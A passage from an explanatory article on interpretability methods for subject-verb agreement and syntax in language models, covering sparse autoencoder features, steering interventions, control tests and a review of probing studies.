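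The corresponding singular features had much less influence. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the model marks plurals and treats a noun without the mark as singular. A classifier with the labels "singular" and "plural" could not have revealed this, because it finds the same boundary whether the model marks both singular and plural or just one of them. Solinsky and Pakhomov obtained similar results for Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

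Some features on plural nouns had no effect on the verb, which shows that a model can encode information about a noun without using it to choose the verb form. Other features worked only in particular circumstances. One appeared to mark plural nouns for people, such as "children", and another affected the verb only when other words came between it and the subject. An experiment on one pair of sentences could therefore miss part of the mechanism or make a special case look like the whole mechanism.

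*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) uses a single axis in each of six models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. It finds the axis by calculating how small changes to the last token's vector would change the model's preference between singular and plural verbs. The estimate settled after 64 prompts, far fewer than the thousands of labelled words that classifiers often need. To change the verb during text generation, the paper reflects the vector to the opposite side of the average along this axis. In the two-number example, reflecting "dogs" along (−1, 2) would move it from (0.5, 2) to (1.55, −0.1), close to "dog" at (1.5, 0).

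An intervention strong enough to produce any output on demand would show little about what the model normally does. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) checks for this with a test similar to the control task, keeping the test sentences but replacing the two verb forms with arbitrary tokens. If an intervention learned on some sentences also works on new ones with the real verbs but not with the arbitrary tokens, it is probably acting on something the model already had. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that changing a vector may also activate a pathway that is normally inactive. It recommends testing each intervention on different words, sentence patterns and distracting nouns.

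### Two sets of conditions at once

A test of use requires labels aligned with vectors, as a classifier does, so that the researcher can find what to remove. It also requires an output that should change after the removal, which is part of what a behavioural probe requires. Both are easy to find for agreement. For whether "Rex" is an animal or a person, the labels are simple, but the researcher also has to find a suitable output, perhaps whether "paw" loses probability relative to "hand" after "Rex lifted his".

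Other properties satisfy only one condition. A researcher could train a classifier to label either "near" or "Rex" as the head of "near Rex", but neither choice predicts which word should become less probable after the removal. If a model's output differs between two kinds of verb that no one has described, researchers have no labels for training a classifier, so they can't get a direction from one.

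Relaxing each condition has a drawback. Elazar and colleagues needed no minimal pairs, because they counted any drop in word-prediction performance. Their method can test nearly any labelled property, but a drop shows only that the removed directions mattered for something. A drop in agreement accuracy suggests more specifically that they mattered for number. A sparse autoencoder trains without labels, but Solinsky and Pakhomov still needed matched singular and plural sentences to find which features concerned number.

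### How researchers match methods to tasks

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in Transformer models, with more than 3,000 individual results. It sorts the methods into behavioural tests, probing (both classifiers and structural probes) and mechanistic studies of a model's components. Only 19% of the studies intervened in a model, so most of this literature cannot distinguish the information a model encodes from the information it uses.

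The behavioural results differed a lot between tasks. On BLiMP, the median score was above 85% for every kind of agreement but below 75% for phenomena that also involve meaning, such as quantifiers and polarity items. Of 147 studies that used probing, 85% reported recovering the syntactic information they looked for, with little difference between phenomena. Graichen and colleagues take this mismatch as further evidence that a successful probe is not a reliable measure of what a model uses. The comparison is rough because the BLiMP scores measure model accuracy, while the probing figure is the share of studies reporting success, and studies that find nothing are less likely to be published.

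Researchers in these studies matched methods to tasks partly for convenience. Most of the research concerns syntax trees, parts of speech and agreement, which Graichen and colleagues describe as relatively easy to study with existing tools, especially in English. Treebanks supply ready-made targets for probes, and BLiMP covers phenomena that are easy to express as minimal pairs. Of the 42 studies that used a benchmark, 29 used BLiMP. One paper, MultiBLiMP, contributed 77% of the agreement scores from outside the standard benchmarks. So if researchers rarely apply a method to a task, that is weak evidence that the method is unsuitable for it.

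The number of probing studies on BERT-like models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023. Graichen and colleagues connect this drop with Belinkov's critical review of probing classifiers. The criticism may well have contributed, but overall research on syntax in these models also peaked in 2022, and researchers were moving from encoders to decoders at the same time.
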